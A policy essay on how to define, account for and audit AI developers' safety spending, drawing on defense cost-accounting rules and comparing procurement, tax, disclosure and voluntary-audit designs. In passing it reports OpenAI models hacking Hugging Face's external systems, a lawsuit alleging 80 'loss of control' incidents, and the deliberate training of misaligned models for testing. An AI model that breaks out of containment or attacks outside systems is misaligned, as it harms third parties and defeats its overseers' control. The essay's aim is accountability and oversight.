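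It would also have to set an hourly rate for chips. Suppose $600 million of the $1,000 million budget pays for chips that could supply 300 million hours a year, and researchers use 240 million of them. If the company divides the cost by the hours used, the rate is $2.50. If it divides by the hours available, the rate is $2, and the remaining $120 million, the cost of idle chips, is counted in all else.

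Interpretability uses 4 million hours and safety evaluations use 2 million. At $2.50 an hour, the two together cost $35 million, including staff. At $2 an hour, they cost $32 million, and the narrow share falls from 3.5 to 3.2 percent. Either rate is defensible, provided the company uses it for every project.

CAS 420's rule on like costs can also be applied to AI safety spending. If the company treats the pay of engineers who maintain its chips as overhead for capability projects, it can't charge some of that pay directly to safety projects and also add a share of the overhead. The exclusion of general and administrative expense is useful too, because without it a company could add part of its executives' pay to safety projects but not to other research, which would raise its safety share without any more safety work.

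These accounts leave out the main cost of delaying a release for safety, which is lost revenue. According to Gan, Anthropic wrote in its registration statement that it had delayed releases and limited early access to some models so that safety measures could keep pace. The lost revenue could be large. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 against $2.38 billion in costs for serving customers, or almost $7 of revenue for every dollar of those costs, and told investors that demand exceeded its available compute.

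CAS 420 counts the costs a company incurs, not the income it gives up. A measure of AI safety spending should do the same, because estimating lost revenue requires guessing what customers would have bought. But if a developer pauses a training run for safety reasons, the idle chips still cost money. The developer could report that cost on a separate line, since counting it as safety research would credit the developer with research it didn't do.

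### Dividing work that serves two ends

Most of the disagreement in the invented budget is about post-training. OpenAI's 2023 announcement describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training, as a current technique for aligning AI. It also makes a model better at following instructions, which customers pay for. A single training run can teach a model both to refuse a request for a weapon and to write better software.

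CAS 420 allocates shared costs, by benefit or cause, to contracts that each have a customer and a recorded cost. Because safety is not a customer with a contract, a developer has to choose another way to divide the $80 million, and three are plausible.

The company could allocate by purpose, charging the whole cost of work to its main purpose. Soni reports that when compute served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, so under its rule an evenly balanced run adds nothing to safety spending. The rule is simple, and an outsider can compare the result with documents from before the work began. But because the rule assigns each cost entirely to one category, the safety share would jump from 3.5 to 11.5 percent if the company reclassified its post-training as mainly for safety.

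Allocation by benefit avoids that jump by splitting the cost, as in the column that counts half of post-training. But gains in safety and usefulness have no common unit, so the half is a convention, and a company could just as easily argue for two-thirds. The Cost Accounting Standards Board abandoned using product lines because of a milder version of this problem.

The third method counts only how much more the work cost than it would have without the safety component. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses this approach for safety testing. It estimates that a large developer could replicate the tests of two nonprofit evaluators for about $25 million, while training a future model would likely cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would then add at most 0.1% to the cost. The post also reports that people at AI companies said most of the burden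 would come from complexity and personnel. A simple budget comparison could miss part of that burden.

Suppose the developer estimates that its post-training would have cost $68 million without the safety component, and that it would have spent $45 million on security just to protect its trade secrets. Suppose also that it splits the costs of post-training and security evenly when it allocates by benefit.

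| Item | By purpose | By benefit | By extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Interpretability | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Post-training | – | $40 million | $12 million |
| Security | – | $30 million | $15 million |
| **Share of $1,000 million** | **3.5%** | **10.5%** | **6.2%** |

Extra cost comes closest to what most people mean by a sacrifice for safety. But the cheaper version of the work never took place, so the $68 million is an estimate by the company, which benefits from making it low. Allocation by purpose, with ties going to capability, is the best choice for a headline figure, but it will understate the effort of a company whose safety work is mostly built into its products. Such a company can correct for this by publishing an estimate of the extra cost, with the assumptions behind it, beside the headline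 figure.

Gan's model gives one reason to pay attention to safety work that also advances capability. In the model, a regulator fixes how a company divides its compute before knowing how safety research works. If the regulator doesn't know how productive the research is, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher, at Gan's baseline budget, than under the best rule it could have chosen had it known. If it doesn't know whether safety work also advances capability, the difference can reach 5.9 points. These numbers depend on assumed risks and a limited set of rules, so they are better evidence that the classification matters than of how much it matters.

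### Interpretability, security, required tests and training runs

Bengio and colleagues include interpretability in their list of safety research, but it may also advance capability, because engineers who understand why a model fails at a task may be able to make it succeed. The AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that spending 25 percent of compute on safety research would advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent on capability directly. At that ratio, the $15 million of interpretability research would advance capability as much as $3 million of direct capability research.

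The defense rules suggest counting all $15 million anyway, because independent research still qualifies when a commercial product also benefits from it. The greater risk is that a company relabels as safety research a project it started to improve performance. An outsider could check for this by looking at the purpose given on the project list and at which team asked for the results.

Security includes at least two kinds of work. The first prevents theft of a model, which protects the public from whoever might steal it and the company from its competitors. Bengio and colleagues list protection against state-level hackers among the measures governments should be ready to require, not among the research areas that their one-third target covers. The second kind keeps a company's own models contained. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the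 external systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Work to prevent another escape fits the definition of safety spending, so a developer should separate it from the $60 million and count it in full. The extra-cost method suits protection against theft better, because every company with valuable secrets pays for some.

The defense exclusion for required work is misleading when applied to safety evaluations that the law requires. Suppose a new law requires $8 million of the developer's $20 million of safety evaluations. If the company excludes the required evaluations, its narrow share falls from 3.5 to 2.7 percent, and it appears to have cut its safety work when the law only made part of that work compulsory. If it includes them, a company that does only the legal minimum gets the same credit as one that does the same work voluntarily. The best answer is to include the required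 evaluations in the total and also report them separately, because some readers may want to know how much testing takes place and others how much the company chose to do.

Safety work inside a large training run is the hardest item to find, because the developer may have recorded all of it under "all else." Suppose $400 million of the $825 million pays for one run. The company spends $4 million removing dangerous biological material from the training data, then $8 million on longer training to recover some of the lost performance. The narrow share rises to 3.9 percent if spending is counted by purpose, which includes only the $4 million, and to 4.7 percent if it is counted by extra cost, which includes the full $12 million.

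Allocation by benefit has no natural limit here. The company could argue that the filter makes the entire model safer and claim half of the run as safety spending, which would put its safety share at 23.5 percent. No other choice in the budget changes that share as much, so a rule should not allow this one.

The extra-cost method can also produce very large numbers. The AI Futures Project imagines companies agreeing to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. If the $400 million run used such an algorithm, the same model would have cost $40 million with the more efficient one, and the method would count the other $360 million as safety spending. That might fairly describe a real sacrifice, but it would also reward a company for inefficiency, and nobody could check the $40 million without a similar run for comparison.

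The cost of a training run is much easier to classify when the run is done only for safety research. For example, OpenAI planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its techniques could detect them. A developer can charge the whole cost of such a run to a safety project.

### Publication in place of classification

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about the work and most of it probably mixes the two. It proposes instead that a company be required to publish the results and code of any research it counts toward the minimum, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. A company that used the required compute for capability research would bear the full cost while its competitors shared the benefit.

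This is a clever way around the definition. It would work well for interpretability, where researchers already publish much of their work, but badly for security, because a company can't publish the details of its defenses without weakening them. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that companies might keep their newest code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models that matter most. The project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability.

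As an alternative to publication, the group suggests letting companies keep the research private. Auditors would confirm that it concerned safety and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its own models. A regulator would adjust the minimum to account for that gain. This version needs the project list, the labels on computing jobs and the hourly rate. Publication alone needs less accounting, but someone still has to measure the compute used for the published work.

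### The same method every year

The defense rules on accounting for costs consistently and recording research costs in the year they are incurred both suit AI developers. A safety technique may protect models for years, but a company that could choose when to report the technique's cost could hide a year of low safety spending.

A full year of data is also much better than a one-week sample. EconoTimes dates Anthropic's sample to July 13–20. Suppose the developer in the example spends about $19 million a week and does all of its safety evaluations in the four weeks before new models come out. Evaluations and interpretability would take about 27 percent of its spending in one of those weeks and 1.5 percent in any other week. Anthropic's week may have been typical, but one week of data isn't enough to tell. Soni reports that the company will publish the measures regularly, which will help if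 it keeps the same labels.

Definitions will have to change as the research does. A list of safety activities written in 2023 would probably have left out the cost of monitoring 30,000 research agents, because nobody had that many to contain. When a contractor changes its accounting, the government can work out the effect on each contract and adjust what it pays. An AI developer has no such payment to adjust, so it needs another rule for comparing years. The simplest is to report spending for the year of the change by both the old and new methods. If the developer began to count half of its post-training as safety spending, it would publish 3.5 percent and 7.5 percent side by side, so readers could see that the increase came from the new definition.

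The company should publish its safety spending both in dollars and as a share of its research budget, because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the research budget doubles to $2,000 million and narrow safety spending rises from $35 million to $50 million. Safety spending has then grown by 43 percent, but its share of the budget has fallen from 3.5 to 2.5 percent.

A pledge that followed these rules would be longer than OpenAI's. It might promise that at least 5 percent of each fiscal year's research spending, including compute priced at the average cost per hour used, will go to safety projects on a list the company fixes before the year begins. Projects that fit safety and capability equally well would count as capability. People could still argue about individual projects, but not about whether a promise of 20 percent means 5 percent.

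## Who would audit AI safety spending and what would follow from a false figure

A company's promise to spend at least 5 percent of its research budget on listed safety projects is precise enough to check. But someone needs the right to check it, and the company has to lose something if its figure is false. Both conditions hold for defense contractors because of the way the government pays them.

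A contractor with cost-type work signs contracts that let government auditors examine its records. The government pays more when the contractor overstates its research costs, so it has a reason to employ the auditors. The government can also refuse to pay, and the contractor must then produce evidence to get the money. In the segment A example, refusing to pay for the misclassified design work would save the government about $3.25 million.

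The AI developer in the invented budget has $1 billion for research and spends $35 million of it on safety under the narrow definition. Suppose it promises to use that definition, then quietly counts half of its post-training spending as well and publishes a figure of $75 million. No customer pays more because of the extra $40 million. Outsiders have no right to see the project list, and nobody has a payment they could withhold in response.

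An AI developer gains from reporting a higher figure for safety spending, which may help it recruit researchers, reassure customers and persuade lawmakers not to regulate it. Like a defense contractor, it is tempted to claim too much, but because the government doesn't reimburse the spending, it can't respond to a false claim by disallowing the cost.

Existing law gives the developer some reason to be careful. If it puts the false figure in documents for investors, they may be able to sue, but they would have to show that the error mattered to them. That could be difficult, because moving $40 million from one research category to another doesn't change the company's profit. Its financial auditors check its total research expense, which would still be correct.

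### What the new AI audits check

Lawmakers and AI companies set up several kinds of outside audit in 2026. None of them appears to require anyone to check safety spending.

| Arrangement | Companies covered | What the auditor examines | Sanction for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the act and the internal controls for it | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
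| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Companies that choose an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | None for declining an audit |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Whether safety controls and monitoring work | None |
| OpenAI's outside evaluators | OpenAI | Models, training and safeguards | None announced |

Illinois has the strictest of these rules. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the state's act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An independent auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with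 the act and explains each deviation. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

The framework must cover topics such as the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the company's responses to them, and the protection of unreleased models from theft. Levi and colleagues do not mention a budget among these topics. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits test whether companies meet their own standards.

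A developer could therefore bring its spending under the Illinois audit voluntarily. If it promised in its framework to devote 5 percent of research spending to safety, the law would require it to do so, and the auditor would probably have to look at the accounts. But a developer has good reason to leave the number out, because a missed percentage is much easier to prove than a poorly managed risk. Illinois would have to require the figure to get it from a reluctant company.

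Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, the NYU center reports.

California instead decided to regulate the auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risks. No company has to hire one, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A designated organization may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

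Earlier drafts gave developers a stronger reason to take part. One would have let a developer defend itself in an injury lawsuit by showing that an approved organization had certified its model. A later draft reduced this defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence.

Starting in January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register before they sell such audits. They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would have banned them from working for that company for a year after the audit. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

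SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. No state law requires companies to report a safety spending figure, so an accounting firm's check of a voluntary one would probably fall outside the definition.

The White House accord commits its signatories to more outside scrutiny, but the commitment isn't enforceable. Each company promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended," according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A committee of the company's board receives the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

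On December 3, 2026, the White House announced dates for some of these steps after meeting the companies. The companies agreed to hire external auditors "to monitor model safety" by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The announced steps don't include a spending report or a penalty for missing a deadline.

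OpenAI had already signed agreements in November with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. It does not list financial records among the materials they can see.

These evaluators could still judge whether work labeled as safety research really is safety research, which accountants can't do. METR, for example, might be able to do this because it will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The Pentagon divides its own checks between engineers and accountants in the same way. An AI developer would have to give its evaluators the project list and computing records, and let them share their conclusions with whoever audited the spending.

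The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Neither it nor other federal audit proposals had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's post on AI safety rules, *United States*. Germer (2026) welcomes the bill in an opinion article, *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

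Records made at the time matter even more for auditing spending than for evaluating model behavior. An evaluator can often test a saved model again a year later, but nobody can reconstruct what thousands of AI agents were working on on a given afternoon unless the company recorded it then.

### Four ways to make a false figure costly

A government could penalize false safety figures through procurement, taxes or a disclosure law. A developer could also hire an accounting firm voluntarily. The table compares each of these designs with the defense system.

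| Design | Access to records | Auditor | Sanction | Who bears the cost | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement condition | A contract clause | DCAA or another government auditor | Withheld payment or a lost contract | The agency, partly through higher prices | Refusing the contract or selling on commercial terms |
| Tax credit or subsidy | The tax authority's or funding agency's powers | Tax examiners with technical help | Lost credit, interest and penalties | Taxpayers | Relabeling capability research |
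| Statutory disclosure | A legal duty to open the accounts | A private firm or a regulator | Civil penalties | Mostly the developer | Stretching the definition |
| Voluntary report | Whatever the company allows | An accounting firm it hires | Bad publicity | The developer | Narrowing the assignment or ending publication |

A procurement condition is legally closest to the defense system. An agency buying an AI model could require the developer to keep a project list, report its safety spending every year and let auditors check both. The agency could also hold back part of the payment until the audit was complete. On a $150 million contract, holding back 5 percent would withhold $7.5 million. A deliberately false figure could also lead to a False Claims Act case if it mattered to the agency's decision to pay.

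The government may not buy enough for this to work. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon averages at most $50 million every six months, about 0.3 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. A developer in that position could give up government work without much harm, or try to avoid the condition by selling on commercial terms.

Another weakness is that the agency loses nothing when the figure is too high. The contract would allow it to refuse payment, but an officer who urgently needs the model would have little reason to delay the purchase over a dispute about post-training costs.

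A tax credit would supply both an auditor and a consequence for a false figure. With a 20 percent credit for safety spending, the developer would be entitled to $7 million on its $35 million, but it would receive $15 million if it counted half of its post-training as safety. The Treasury would lose the extra $8 million, so examiners would have a reason to look for it and could deny that part of the credit.

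The credit also gives the developer a stronger reason to do the relabeling, which now brings it $8 million in cash where before it brought only goodwill. The tax authority would need engineers to help it decide which work counts as safety.

Most of the credit would probably go to safety work that the developer was already doing. Data on defense contractors from 1963 to 1981 suggest that a 1 percent fall in the cost of research raises research spending by roughly 0.3 percent. If safety research responded in the same way, the 20 percent credit would raise the developer's spending by $2.1 million and cost the government about $7.4 million, or 28 cents of new safety research per dollar of credit. This estimate is very rough because the data are old and come from a different industry. A credit only for spending above an earlier year's level would put less money toward work already under way, but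 the developer would gain by understating its spending in that earlier year.

US tax returns are also confidential, so the public would learn nothing from the credit unless the law separately required publication. A grant for named projects would be easier to police, since the funding agency would approve the work in advance and could stop later payments. But the developer would no longer choose the research independently.

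A disclosure law can give auditors access to a developer's records and penalize false figures without the government paying the developer. It could require every large developer to calculate its safety spending by a fixed method, publish the figure, and have an independent auditor check it. Illinois already has many of the rules this would need, including rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and it can charge developers fees to cover the state's costs.

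Its penalties are too small for this purpose, though. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a $3 million penalty would be less than an hour's revenue. A fixed maximum is also the same for a $4 million overstatement as for a $40 million one. The defense penalty for expressly unallowable costs is a better model because it equals the improper charge and doubles after a warning. If the same rule applied to the amount of the overstatement, the developer would owe $40 million for its false figure, or $80 million after a warning.

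Such a penalty would be fair only where the rule was clear. If the law said only that safety spending includes work that reduces harm, the company could defend counting half or perhaps all of its post-training. A similar dispute, over what "required" means in defense contracts, has lasted since the 1970s. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by penalizing the company for departing from its published method, but not for honest disagreements about what counts as safety spending.

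Audits by accounting firms could start soonest because they need no legislation. A developer would publish its method and hire a firm to check its safety spending figure. The audit would probably cost much more than the $45,000 average for work private firms do for DCAA, because the firm would have to examine computing records as well as accounts.

The developer would also decide how much the firm examined. The firm might confirm only that the listed projects add up to $75 million and match the accounts. To find the relabeled post-training, it would have to test whether each project belonged on the list, which takes technical knowledge. A company could pay for only the first check and advertise the result as proof of its commitment to safety.

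The Pentagon's Inspector General faulted most of the private audits it examined, even though DCAA assigned the work and the contractor didn't choose the auditor. Under a voluntary arrangement, an AI developer could choose its auditor, replace it after an unwelcome finding or stop publishing altogether. A voluntary audit would still be a useful trial. It would show, before lawmakers require it, whether a company can classify its computing jobs and apply one definition of safety spending for a whole year.

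Employees may be the best check under any of these designs, because an engineer knows when her capability project has been renamed as safety work. The False Claims Act's reward for employees who sue would help only with the procurement condition. Illinois bans retaliation and requires an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who reported a problem. A disclosure law could also give employees who report a false figure part of the penalty.

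The disclosure law is the best of the four for a claim made to the public, as long as the penalty grows with the misstatement. It reaches developers that sell nothing to the government, and it doesn't pay them to inflate their figures. But it needs the most political support. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers.

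### Objections to using spending as a measure

Money spent on safety may achieve nothing. Nobody could have predicted from a correct figure for OpenAI's safety spending that its agents would break into Hugging Face. A developer can even look worse on this measure because it became more efficient. If the invented developer finds a way to run the same evaluations for $10 million instead of $20 million and spends the savings on capabilities, its safety share falls from 3.5 to 2.5 percent with no loss of safety.

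This is a good reason not to use spending to measure how safe a model is. Spending can show whether a company put the resources into safety that it claimed to, which would be useful in cases such as California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges both 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that prioritizes growth over safety, according to ITPro. Audited spending would be evidence about the company's priorities, while the outside evaluators' tests would be better evidence about control.

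Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools," according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. A spending audit would have the same weakness if nobody had to act on its findings.

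The objection about relabeling is harder to answer. Suppose a regulator requires the developer to spend 5 percent of its budget on safety. The developer would need to report another $15 million, and it could do so by reclassifying less than a fifth of its $80 million post-training budget as safety, without changing any researcher's work. Defense contractors had a similar incentive before 1971 to relabel research as bid preparation.

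A project list fixed before the year begins makes the change easier to see, because the post-training project would already have a stated purpose, but a company could still write a more flattering purpose the following year. Publishing the figure without requiring a minimum would weaken the incentive to relabel, since the developer wouldn't have to reach a set number, though it would still want to look better than its competitors. If lawmakers set a minimum, they should expect some of the reported increase to come from relabeling existing work.

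A detailed project list could also expose trade secrets. A rival might learn which research methods a developer considers promising from how many chip hours each one gets. Access could be limited, as it is with the Pentagon's restricted database, so that an auditor would see the full list and the public would see only totals for evaluations, interpretability, post-training and security.

Under SB 813, a verification organization that redacts its annual report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A company reporting its safety spending could follow the same rule. For example, it could disclose that it spent $6 million on a security project but withhold the project's description, explaining that the details would help thieves. A regulator could then ask for the full version.

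Secrecy creates the opposite problem, because the public learns nothing from a confidential report. In August 2026, the White House and several developers reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models, but the White House wouldn't publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules." A safety spending figure based on an unpublished method would deserve the same criticism.

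A published method, a total for each category and a signed audit opinion would address much of the concern about confidentiality. Shareholders rely on a company's financial statements in this way without seeing its ledgers. But they depend on the auditor to have checked the statements against the ledgers, and confidential records can become unreliable when nobody checks them, as the one-dollar entries in the Pentagon's database suggest.

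The public also depends on the auditor being free to report its findings. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article about safety evaluations, proposes that evaluators control their technical conclusions, while companies may correct errors and identify dangerous details. An independent reviewer would decide what to withhold, and the published version would record any important disagreement. The report on the invented developer would then print the company's 7.5 percent beside the auditor's 3.5 percent and explain that they disagree about $40 million of post-training.
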